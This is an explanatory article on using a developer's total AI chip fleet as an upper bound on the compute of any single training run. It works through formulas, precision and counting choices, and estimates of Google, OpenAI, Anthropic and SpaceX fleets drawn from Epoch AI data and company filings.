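# How far a developer's total chip fleet overstates the compute of any single training run

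## What is a fleet-based upper bound on training compute?

A fleet-based upper bound on training compute is the most arithmetic that all of a company's AI chips together could have done in a given period. It is therefore a ceiling on the compute of any single training run the company carried out in that period. The bound is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip and the length of the period, all of which an outsider can estimate without any information about the run itself. It is usually far above the compute of the run, because companies also use their chips to answer customers' requests, run experiments and do other business, and because no run reaches the chips' full advertised speed.

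Compute means both computing power and the amount of calculation it performs. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium chip. A company's fleet is all the accelerators that an analyst attributes to it on a given date, and it matters a lot whether the analyst counts chips the company owns, chips in operation or chips it uses.

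### Counting the arithmetic of a training run

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. Training sets those numbers. To train a language model, a program has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing an AI system. According to the paper, the amount of compute depends on the system's architecture, the number of weights, the data, how often the developer reuses that data, and the training algorithm.

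Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 500 billion parameters and just under 21 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6.2×10^25 FLOP. In mid-2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, some eight times as much. It also estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

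Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they worked also gives a run's total training compute. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses this hardware-based method to estimate what 41 leading models cost to train. The researchers often could not find out how long a run had lasted, but they could more often estimate its chip-hours. A chip-hour is one accelerator reserved for one hour, whatever it computes.

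### Why an outsider starts from the chips

A developer's stated training compute is hard for outsiders to check. The rule of thumb requires the parameter and token counts, which developers of leading models mostly keep private. The hardware method requires the run's logs, which are just as private.

Chips are harder to hide than data, algorithms or trained models. Sastry and colleagues point out that these other inputs and outputs are easy to share and hard to control, whereas AI hardware is physical and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. They add that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of power. One policy mechanism they discuss is estimating what AI developers can do from public information about how much compute they have.

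Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates of chips sold, based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analyst coverage. Estimating how many chips each developer has is harder because developers rarely disclose this. Epoch AI (2026) often has to infer it from their electric power or spending, and acknowledges that its ranges involve some guesswork. Fleet size, the first input to the bound, is therefore an estimate, and for some developers the range is wide.

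### The two formulas

Write N for the number of chips in the fleet, p for the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and T for the length of the period in seconds. The fleet-based upper bound is

B = N × p × T.

For the run, let n be the number of chips that worked on it, t its duration, and u its utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that became useful model arithmetic. The compute of the run is

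C = n × p × t × u.

Utilisation falls short of 1 because chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and because they stop when something breaks. Dividing the first formula by the second cancels the peak speed and leaves the overstatement factor:

B/C = (N/n) × (T/t) × (1/u).

Each of the three terms is at least 1, as long as the fleet count includes every chip the run used and the period covers the whole run. If either condition fails, B is no longer an upper bound. The first condition can easily fail. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, so a count of the chips they own could be smaller than the number they train on.

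An invented example shows the sizes involved. A company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the period is one year, or about 3.15×10^7 seconds. The bound is then

100,000 × 10^15 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 3.2×10^27 FLOP.

During that year the company trains a model on 20,000 of the chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The run consumes 43.2 million chip-hours, and its compute is

20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8×10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2×10^25 FLOP,

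the same total as for the 500-billion-parameter model above. The overstatement factor is about 51, which is 5 (chips) × 4.1 (time) × 2.5 (utilisation). No single term is extreme. The factor gets large because the terms multiply, and for the same reason an outsider who can tighten any one of them by half tightens the whole bound by half.

Different combinations of chip count and training time can give the same total. All 100,000 chips running at the same 40% would, in theory, have finished the job in 18 days. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-3, which took two weeks to train in 2020, would take under two hours on Colossus, xAI's large computing cluster.

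T/t and 1/u each have a fairly plain meaning. N/n is a bundle of causes. Take the 80,000 chips in the example that did not work on the run:

- 10,000 sat in crates or in half-built halls, bought but not yet installed.
- The company rented 20,000 to other firms or used them for business unrelated to its AI models.
- 35,000 served users of models the company had already trained. Running a trained model is called inference.
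- 15,000 ran experiments and trained other models.

The fivefold gap then splits into four factors, 100/90 × 90/70 × 70/35 × 35/20, or about 1.1 × 1.3 × 2 × 1.75. A checker who learns only that 10,000 chips were still in crates can remove just the first factor.

Site limits are also part of N/n, but they do not form a fifth group. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally keep them close together to keep that communication efficient. If the company's largest site has room for only 20,000 of its research chips, the other 15,000 may run experiments because they cannot join the big run. Listing them under both experiments and site limits would count them twice. The reason they were left out of the run starts to matter when estimating what the company could have done rather than what it did, because experiments can be cancelled quickly but a data centre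 cannot be moved quickly.

### Two choices that come before any evidence

Two analysts with identical information about a company can still publish very different bounds.

One reason is numerical precision. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them coarser but lets the chip process more of them per second, and peak speed at 8-bit precision is about twice that at 16-bit. Dataku's *AI hardware beyond NVIDIA* (2025) lists an 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the Nvidia H100, for years the standard AI chip, so its 16-bit peak is close to 10^15. The chip in the invented example has roughly the same 16-bit peak. If the 8-bit peak is used instead, the same fleet has a bound of 6.3×10^27 FLOP, and the overstatement factor rises from 51 to 101 even though the run is unchanged.

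The right precision depends on what the bound is for. A true ceiling has to use the fastest number format in which the developer might have trained, because a run in 8-bit arithmetic could exceed a bound calculated at 16 bits. For describing a known run, that run's own format is the better choice. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic but the analyst counts the fleet at 8 bits, p no longer cancels in B/C unless u is also measured against the 8-bit peak, which changes the example's 40% to 20%. An analyst who multiplies an 8-bit peak by a utilisation figure measured against the 16-bit peak will credit the run with twice the compute it used.

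The other choice is the date of the count. Fleets grow quickly, and N in the formula is a single number. Suppose the invented company began the year with 40,000 chips, added to them at a steady pace and ended it with 160,000, so that the average was 100,000. The choice of date and the choice of precision together give six bounds for one company in one year:

| Chips counted | Bound at 16-bit (FLOP) | Overstatement factor | Bound at 8-bit (FLOP) | Overstatement factor |
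|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year (40,000) | 1.3×10^27 | 20 | 2.5×10^27 | 41 |
| Average (100,000) | 3.2×10^27 | 51 | 6.3×10^27 | 101 |
| End of year (160,000) | 5.0×10^27 | 81 | 1.0×10^28 | 162 |

The highest bound is eight times the lowest. The start-of-year figure can be too low to serve as a ceiling because it leaves out chips that arrived in February and worked until December. The end-of-year figure is a safe ceiling, but it counts a full year of work from chips that arrived in the last week. The average number of chips, if available, gives an exact total for the year, because multiplying it by T gives the same result as adding up the fleet day by day.

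If the outsider also knows roughly when the run took place, they can do better by counting the fleet over those months alone. This brings T/t down towards 1. It also makes the date chosen for the fleet count matter much less, because a fleet changes less in 90 days than in 365.

### H100-equivalents and their limits

Fleets mix chips of different kinds and generations, so their size is usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than as a simple chip count. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The dense figure excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure.

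In the formulas, N and n can both be measured in H100e, and p is then the peak speed of an H100. This avoids overstating N/n when a developer trains on its newest chips and uses the older ones for other work, since the ratio is then higher in chips than in computing power. One H100e running at peak for a year does about 6.2×10^22 operations at 8 bits, or half that at 16 bits.

The bound can vary greatly with the date of the fleet estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for OpenAI of 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A bound for 2025 is 4.5 times as high if it uses the second number instead of the first. The average for the year also depends on how capacity grew. It is about 1.06 million H100e if capacity grew by the same amount each month and about 0.9 million if it grew by the same percentage.

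H100e measure only peak arithmetic. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, counts as one H100e because it has the same 8-bit peak as the H100 in Dataku's comparison, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80. The extra memory helps a lot with inference, because a model answering a long request has to keep the text so far in memory, and chips often spend more time fetching data than calculating. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the same stock of chips, with a fixed H100e count, could have produced anywhere from 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, a fortyfold range that depends on how long the requests were.

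To capture this, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. Its Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data and finds that capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the finding, the comparison covers all AI chips sold up to the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the 90% range for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1. Nvidia's Blackwell chips account for most of the difference, with about 73% of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of the peak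 arithmetic.

The index estimates what hardware could do, and it can be well off. In a check with the language model Kimi K3, according to the same report, Nvidia's GB300 reached about half the throughput that the index implied. The 4.6 figure is therefore less precise than it looks, but the direction of the gap is hard to dispute because the newer chips have gained so much in memory.

The bound still holds, because training compute is a count of operations and no amount of memory lets a chip exceed its peak. The problem is with N/n, because H100e are a poor guide to how much of its fleet a company needs to serve users. By Li's figures, agentic inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute rose by a factor of about 1.8 in one year. If a company's fleet changed in step with the world's and its users asked for no more than before, it could have served them with a little over half as much of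 its peak arithmetic per request and put the rest into training. Users did ask for more, so determining how a fleet was actually divided requires evidence.

### What counts as one run

The denominator is also ambiguous, because developers build a modern language model in stages, and "the training run" can mean one stage or all of them.

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the model is trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns the result into a usable product. Its older forms, such as fine-tuning on good examples and training on human ratings of the model's answers, were enhancements that followed the main work. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training at some developers, has the model attempt tasks many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful ones more likely. The chips mostly run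 inference while the model makes those attempts, but this inference counts toward C because training depends on the attempts it produces.

Synthetic data is a harder case. Developers use existing models to write or rewrite training text for a new model, which can take a lot of compute before the new model exists. This text is arguably an input like any other, and nobody counts the electricity people used to write web pages toward the run that trains on them. But if the compute for generating text is left out, a developer could use much of its compute on a large teacher model, train a smaller model on the teacher's output, and report a modest figure for the smaller model.

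Experiments also use part of a developer's fleet. Cottier and colleagues count only the final training run in most of their results, and they exclude fine-tuned versions of models already on their list to avoid double counting. For four models, they also counted experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, and estimated total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They based this range on older models such as GPT-3 and BLOOM, so it may well be too low for current practice.

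Counting more work as part of the training run raises C but leaves B unchanged, so the overstatement factor shrinks. If the 6.2×10^25 FLOP in the invented example is pre-training alone, and reinforcement learning adds half as much again, the factor falls from 51 to 34. If generating synthetic data used another 3.1×10^25 FLOP, counting that too lowers the factor to 25. If instead the 6.2×10^25 FLOP covers the complete final run, and we also count everything that led up to it, Cottier and colleagues' range lowers the factor to between 13 and 42.

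The most useful definition of C counts only the final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training, including reinforcement learning, that produced a released model. R&D compute also includes experiments, synthetic data, and models the company never released. This definition keeps C close to what developers and outside analysts usually try to state for a single model. It leaves the teacher-model loophole open, so a checker concerned about it should compare the bound with R&D compute instead. If a developer reports only pre-training and a checker includes reinforcement learning, their figures can differ by a large factor even when they agree on the chip fleet.

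## Which chips should the bound count?

The N in the formula could be any of four different counts of a company's chips:

- Bought chips are everything the company has paid for, including chips in transit, in storage or in half-wired racks.
- Operating chips are those it has installed and switched on.
- Controlled chips are the operating chips it can direct. This count leaves out chips it rents to others and adds chips it rents from them.
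- Laboratory chips are those its AI laboratory may use after the rest of the business has taken its share.

If a company buys its own hardware, the chip counts usually get smaller from the top of this list to the bottom, but a company that rents may have bought almost no chips and still control more than a million.

The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) are closest to the count of laboratory chips. Epoch AI calls a chip "used" if the developer has it available, so a rented chip that sits idle for a week still counts.

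### Google, from purchase to laboratory

The four counts differ widely at Google, which probably owns more AI computing power than any other company. It rents out much of that power and uses some of the rest for search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. About 3.73 million of this was in Google's own TPUs and 1.23 million in Nvidia chips. Each estimate is the median of many simulations that draw uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, so the estimates do not add or multiply exactly.

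The first deduction is for chips that Google owned but had not yet started up. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its seller records the revenue. At that point the chip may still be on its way to a server manufacturer, and someone must then install the finished server in a data centre. Epoch AI assumes this takes between one and a half and six months, but admits that detailed evidence is lacking. Its main reference point is the cloud company CoreWeave, which reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year. New designs can take much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months after the cloud companies had received the servers.

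A delay of a few months matters this much only because the fleet is growing so fast. The chips operating today are roughly those owned when the delay began. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, so its fleet grew about 3.7-fold during 2025. If that growth was smooth, a one-quarter delay means that 72% of the owned chips were running at the end of 2025, compared with 85% for half a quarter and 52% for two quarters. Epoch AI's estimate is 69% (interval 55% to 88%), or about 3.42 million operating H100e. In a fleet growing 20% a year, a one-quarter delay would leave under 5% of the chips idle.

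A single typical delay can also mislead when some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives the extreme case of two-thirds of chips waiting a year while the rest start almost at once. At Google's growth rate, assuming a one-year delay for every chip would imply that 27% of the fleet was running, when the true share would be 52%. That undercount could make an upper bound too low. Uncertainty about the delay also affects the world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and 12 million if it was two.

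The second deduction is for operating chips that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, did not use. The best evidence comes from Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet. She told a conference that Google expected to give about half of its 2025 computing capacity to Google Cloud, which sells computing to other companies. On an earnings call in February 2026, Alphabet forecast that the cloud business would get "just over half" of machine-learning compute in 2026. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the split refers to electric power, money or FLOP/s.

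Half for the cloud business does not mean half for DeepMind. Google Cloud also sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's family of language models, and the chips that run Gemini for business customers count towards DeepMind in Epoch AI's model. Meanwhile, the half outside the cloud business includes advertising, translation, mapping and much else. The model therefore needs DeepMind's share of each half:

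DeepMind has 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, so its share of the total is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%.

The 35% estimate has an interval of 20% to 61% and rests mainly on a comparison with competitors. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so Epoch AI doubts that serving Gemini to businesses used more than one million of the roughly two million H100e in the cloud half.

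The evidence for the 57% estimate, with an interval of 40% to 81%, is more varied but no stronger. Alphabet reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on a line that mostly covers shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also pays less for computing, because it designs its own chips and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit margin. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40% of all Google's compute. Since the cloud business uses half of that compute, DeepMind's share would be 80% of the rest, before counting any chips that run Gemini for consumers. Epoch AI itself points out that this is hard to reconcile with the very large number of AI chips that Google's advertising business alone needs.

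Epoch AI says both of DeepMind's shares required "significant guesswork". For 2024 it had no statement from Alphabet about the split and chose a range of 25% to 75% for DeepMind's overall share, which it calls a fairly unprincipled guess. The result is 420,000 H100e, with an interval of 214,000 to 775,000.

The chain gives an estimate of 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The top of that interval is 2.5 times the bottom. If we treat the inputs as independent, knowing DeepMind's exact share of Google's chips would reduce that ratio to about 1.8. Knowing the exact installation delay instead would reduce it only to about 2.2, so most of the uncertainty comes from how Google divides its chips.

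Epoch AI does not publish a count of the chips Google controlled, but its medians imply one. The cloud half had about 1.7 million operating H100e. If 35% of these served Gemini, roughly 1.1 million were rented to outside customers or running other companies' models, leaving Google in control of about 2.3 million across both halves. The table gives all four counts and the most arithmetic each group of chips could have done in 90 days at 8-bit peak speed.

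| Google, end of 2025 | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Bound for 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 7.7×10^28 |
| Operating | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | 5.3×10^28 |
| Controlled | about 2.3 million | none published | 3.6×10^28 |
| Available to DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.4×10^28 |

The bound is about 3.2 times as high if it counts all the chips bought rather than only those DeepMind could use. Installation delay accounts for a factor of 1.5, and sharing the fleet with other users accounts for a factor of 2.2.

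The right count depends on what could have stopped a chip from joining the run. Chips still in crates cannot run, so leaving them out is safe if the estimated delay is right. Contracts keep rented-out chips away from Google's own models until they expire or someone breaks them. But only a management decision kept Google from giving DeepMind all 2.3 million chips it controlled instead of 1.58 million, and managers can change their minds. The controlled count is therefore the better basis for estimating what Google could have done, and the DeepMind count for what it probably did. However, the DeepMind count includes chips that run Gemini inside other Google products, and DeepMind's researchers may have no say over those. The same choice arises for Meta, which uses a large part of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

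The median, 1.58 million H100e, is also the wrong number for an upper bound, because under the model there is an even chance that DeepMind had more. The bound should use the top of the interval, 2.55 million, which leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the count is too low if the guesses behind the interval are sound.

### Chips that belong to someone else

Counting owned chips makes the bound too loose for Google and false for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e available at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, but cloud suppliers owned nearly all of these chips. A ceiling based on owned chips would therefore be far below the compute the two companies had available for training.

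xAI, the developer of the Grok models, did both. In 2024 it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s in a cluster it rented from Oracle, and by September of that year it had the first 100,000 chips of its own Colossus site near Memphis running. A count of xAI's own chips at the end of 2024 is much larger than the Grok 2 cluster, so the resulting bound would hold for that run. It would hold by luck, since the count leaves out every chip the run used. Epoch AI thinks xAI may well have kept the Oracle cluster through 2026, and adds 30,000 to 120,000 H100e to its estimate for the end of 2025 to cover rented chips and smaller sites.

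To estimate Anthropic's rented fleet at the end of 2025, Epoch AI starts from a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo may be biased, since OpenAI is a rival and was trying to impress its investors, and Epoch AI gives the figure a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of this power. Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than the rest of the fleet, which brings the average down to about 865 H100e per megawatt. The estimated total is 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

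Amazon's building sites offer some support. A campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. Another site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had about 200,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above one million is plausible. The spending figures fit less well with the memo, which gave Anthropic nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

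Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers, and it is unclear whether to count the chips they use for this. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and the chips involved may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI did not pay for them, and Epoch AI leaves them out. Anthropic does pay for the equivalent chips at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its total includes them, and they make up roughly 10% of it. The two companies' figures are therefore not quite comparable. A bound on training should count these chips if the developer could switch them from serving customers to training, but the developer often lacks the operational control to do this.

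### How well do two estimates of OpenAI's fleet agree?

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its total power capacity over time. It reported 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides this power by the draw of each type of chip, including its server and network equipment. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is worth 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s is worth about 1,210 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases in each year resembled Nvidia's sales, shifted by the installation delay. A longer delay means fewer of the newer chips had been installed by the end of the year, so the same 1.9 gigawatts comes to fewer H100e.

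The alternative method starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It converts these yearly totals into a rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the rental price of a chip. Epoch AI used the same approach for its estimate of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2024. Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.58 billion a year, and an H100e cost about $1.95 an hour, or $17,100 a year, which gives 209,000 H100e.

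For OpenAI, the two methods give these results:

| OpenAI's fleet (H100e) | From power disclosures | 90% interval | From cloud spending | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 506,000 | 297,000–773,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.24–2.17 million | 1.64 million | 1.14–2.41 million |

The medians of the power and spending estimates differ by about 6% for 2025. For 2024 the spending estimate is 32% higher, but its interval is wide enough to cover about 90% of the power estimate's interval. Growth was 4.5-fold by the power estimate and 3.2-fold by the spending estimate. Rounding may explain part of the 2024 gap. OpenAI rounded its power figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, and an error of 50 megawatts is 8% of the 0.6 gigawatts for 2024 but under 3% of the 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. The spending method requires a guess about how a bill that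 more than doubled in a year was spread over the months. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions.

The close match between the two estimates for 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent. OpenAI did not specify whether its gigawatts covered only computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. If they covered the whole building, the power-based estimate would be up to about 30% lower. Epoch AI assumed they covered only computing equipment, partly because this agreed better with the spending-based estimate. The agreement still makes a large error unlikely, because two such different methods could have differed by more than a factor of two. A cautious ceiling for the end of 2025 would use the higher of the two upper limits, 2.41 million H100e, which is about 40% above the preferred median.

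### When chips change hands

When owners rent out chips on a large scale, two companies can both count the same chip. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, began renting out chips this way later that year. Its filing for a stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agreements made in May that give Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus and the newer Colossus II for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic got all of the original site, now called Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and SpaceX moved its own training to the newer one. Those chips are equivalent to about 280,000 H100e.

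Epoch AI puts SpaceX's total fleet in mid-2026 at around 1.4 million H100e, of which about 1.1 million remained for its AI laboratory, now called SpaceXAI. Adding everything Anthropic uses to the 1.4 million that SpaceX owns would count Colossus 1 twice, because SpaceX owns it and Anthropic uses it. Adding Anthropic's fleet to Google's owned fleet would likewise double-count the TPUs that Google rents to Anthropic. A total across companies has to count every chip by its owner or every chip by its user.

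Even specialists sometimes count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a correction to its estimates of chip ownership, which had listed Nvidia chips under Oracle without properly subtracting them from the category for all other owners. The error inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%.

For a bound on one developer's compute, counting a chip twice is less harmful than leaving it out. If Colossus 1 stays in SpaceXAI's count after Anthropic has moved in, SpaceXAI's bound is looser than it needs to be, but it still holds. But if the site is dropped from SpaceXAI's count and not added to Anthropic's, Anthropic could train a model on chips that its bound doesn't include.

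A company can rent out chips while renting others for itself. Google rents out TPUs and has agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips, probably equivalent to another 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. In Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, a Google Cloud spokesperson calls this "bridge capacity" to meet demand for a business product. The legal owner can also be a third party. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had begun leasing capacity for what it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land, power and buildings and run the sites. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to buy Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and lease them to Anthropic.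 If that is right, neither the designer of those chips nor their user owns them.

Some of these arrangements could end quickly. Either side can leave the Google deal with 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, according to NewsGhana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*. Others have grown within months. In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic's agreement was worth nearly $45 billion over three years. By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic expects full capacity in December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month, and that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's filing does not give the number of chips of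 each kind it uses. At the price Google is paying, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 940,000 H100e, but the two companies may well pay different prices.

A count can go out of date before a training run ends. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 and an expansion of about 200,000 H100e at the Indiana campus would have brought the total to nearly 1.7 million by the middle of 2026, without its other new contracts. For a run that summer, a bound based on the December count would be at least a quarter too low.

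When chips change hands during the period, each company's bound should include a chip only for the days the company had it. Suppose that all of Colossus 1 passed to Anthropic on 1 June 2026, though the handover was actually gradual. At 8-bit peak speed, the site could do about 1.7×10^28 FLOP in the year, of which 0.7×10^28 belongs in SpaceXAI's bound and 1.0×10^28 in Anthropic's. Counting chips only on 1 January would assign all of it to SpaceXAI, while counting only on 31 December would assign all of it to Anthropic.

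## How much compute goes to serving users?

Even if we count only the chips available to an AI laboratory, some of them serve users rather than train models. Most evidence on their share comes from company finances, which measure spending rather than chips. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. If chips were divided in the same proportions as spending, excluding the quarter of the fleet that serves users would divide the overstatement factor by only about 1.3.

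### OpenAI's compute bill

Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute budget from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Training and research then come to $5 billion, and inference is 26% of the $6.8 billion total. The inference share doesn't depend much on this assumption. It would be 23% if OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, and 31% if it had not spread the cost at all.

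The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI checked the result against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion, and the two together imply a plausible margin of about 50% on inference.

A larger omission is the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have used less for this than OpenAI used for its own inference. If the two amounts had been equal, inference would have taken 42% of the combined total. But Epoch AI also leaves those Microsoft chips out of OpenAI's fleet, so 26% is the right share to subtract from its fleet count.

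OpenAI's total cloud spending for 2025 is better documented than how it was divided between inference and research. Epoch AI's fleet estimate used a cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Cape Fear Advisors cite press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft. The Microsoft payments are consistent with the size of the cloud bill, but they don't separate inference from research. If inference had again cost 49 cents per dollar of revenue, as in 2024, it would have come to about $6.4 billion, or 39% of the bill, leaving roughly three-fifths for R&D. This extrapolation would overstate inference's share if serving had become cheaper relative to revenue.

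### Anthropic's prospectus

Much better figures exist for Anthropic because it has filed to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, with the usual warning that the information was incomplete and could change. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and Tom's Hardware both give its total for compute and infrastructure as $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware combined that total with other lines in the filing to estimate how Anthropic used the compute.

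| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filing |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filing |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Tom's Hardware, from the two lines above |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million | Tom's Hardware estimate |
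| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

The 27% is a maximum, presumably because the cost of revenue can include non-compute expenses such as customer support. The estimates for free access are also maximums, and are probably well above the true figures. The estimate for early 2025 is almost as large as Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, which was $120 million according to Hindustan Times. Including the maximum for free users raises the serving share for the first half of 2026 to 34%, leaving at least 66% for training, research and staff use.

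Serving costs grew 2.3-fold between the two half-years while revenue grew 14-fold. Greater efficiency can explain only part of this gap, because Anthropic reports that customers wanted more compute than it had. The 27% therefore reflects the compute Anthropic gave its customers, who would have used more.

Anthropic has since amended the filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes the 2 November version, which added the third quarter, and notes that its interim accounts are unaudited. The half-year figures are very likely unaudited too. Sacra, a research firm, reports in its company profile *Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. A further amendment on 10 November put purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, at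 $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about 1.8 times annualized third-quarter spending. Most of these contracts are for chips that have not yet arrived, so they can't be used to estimate the compute of finished runs.

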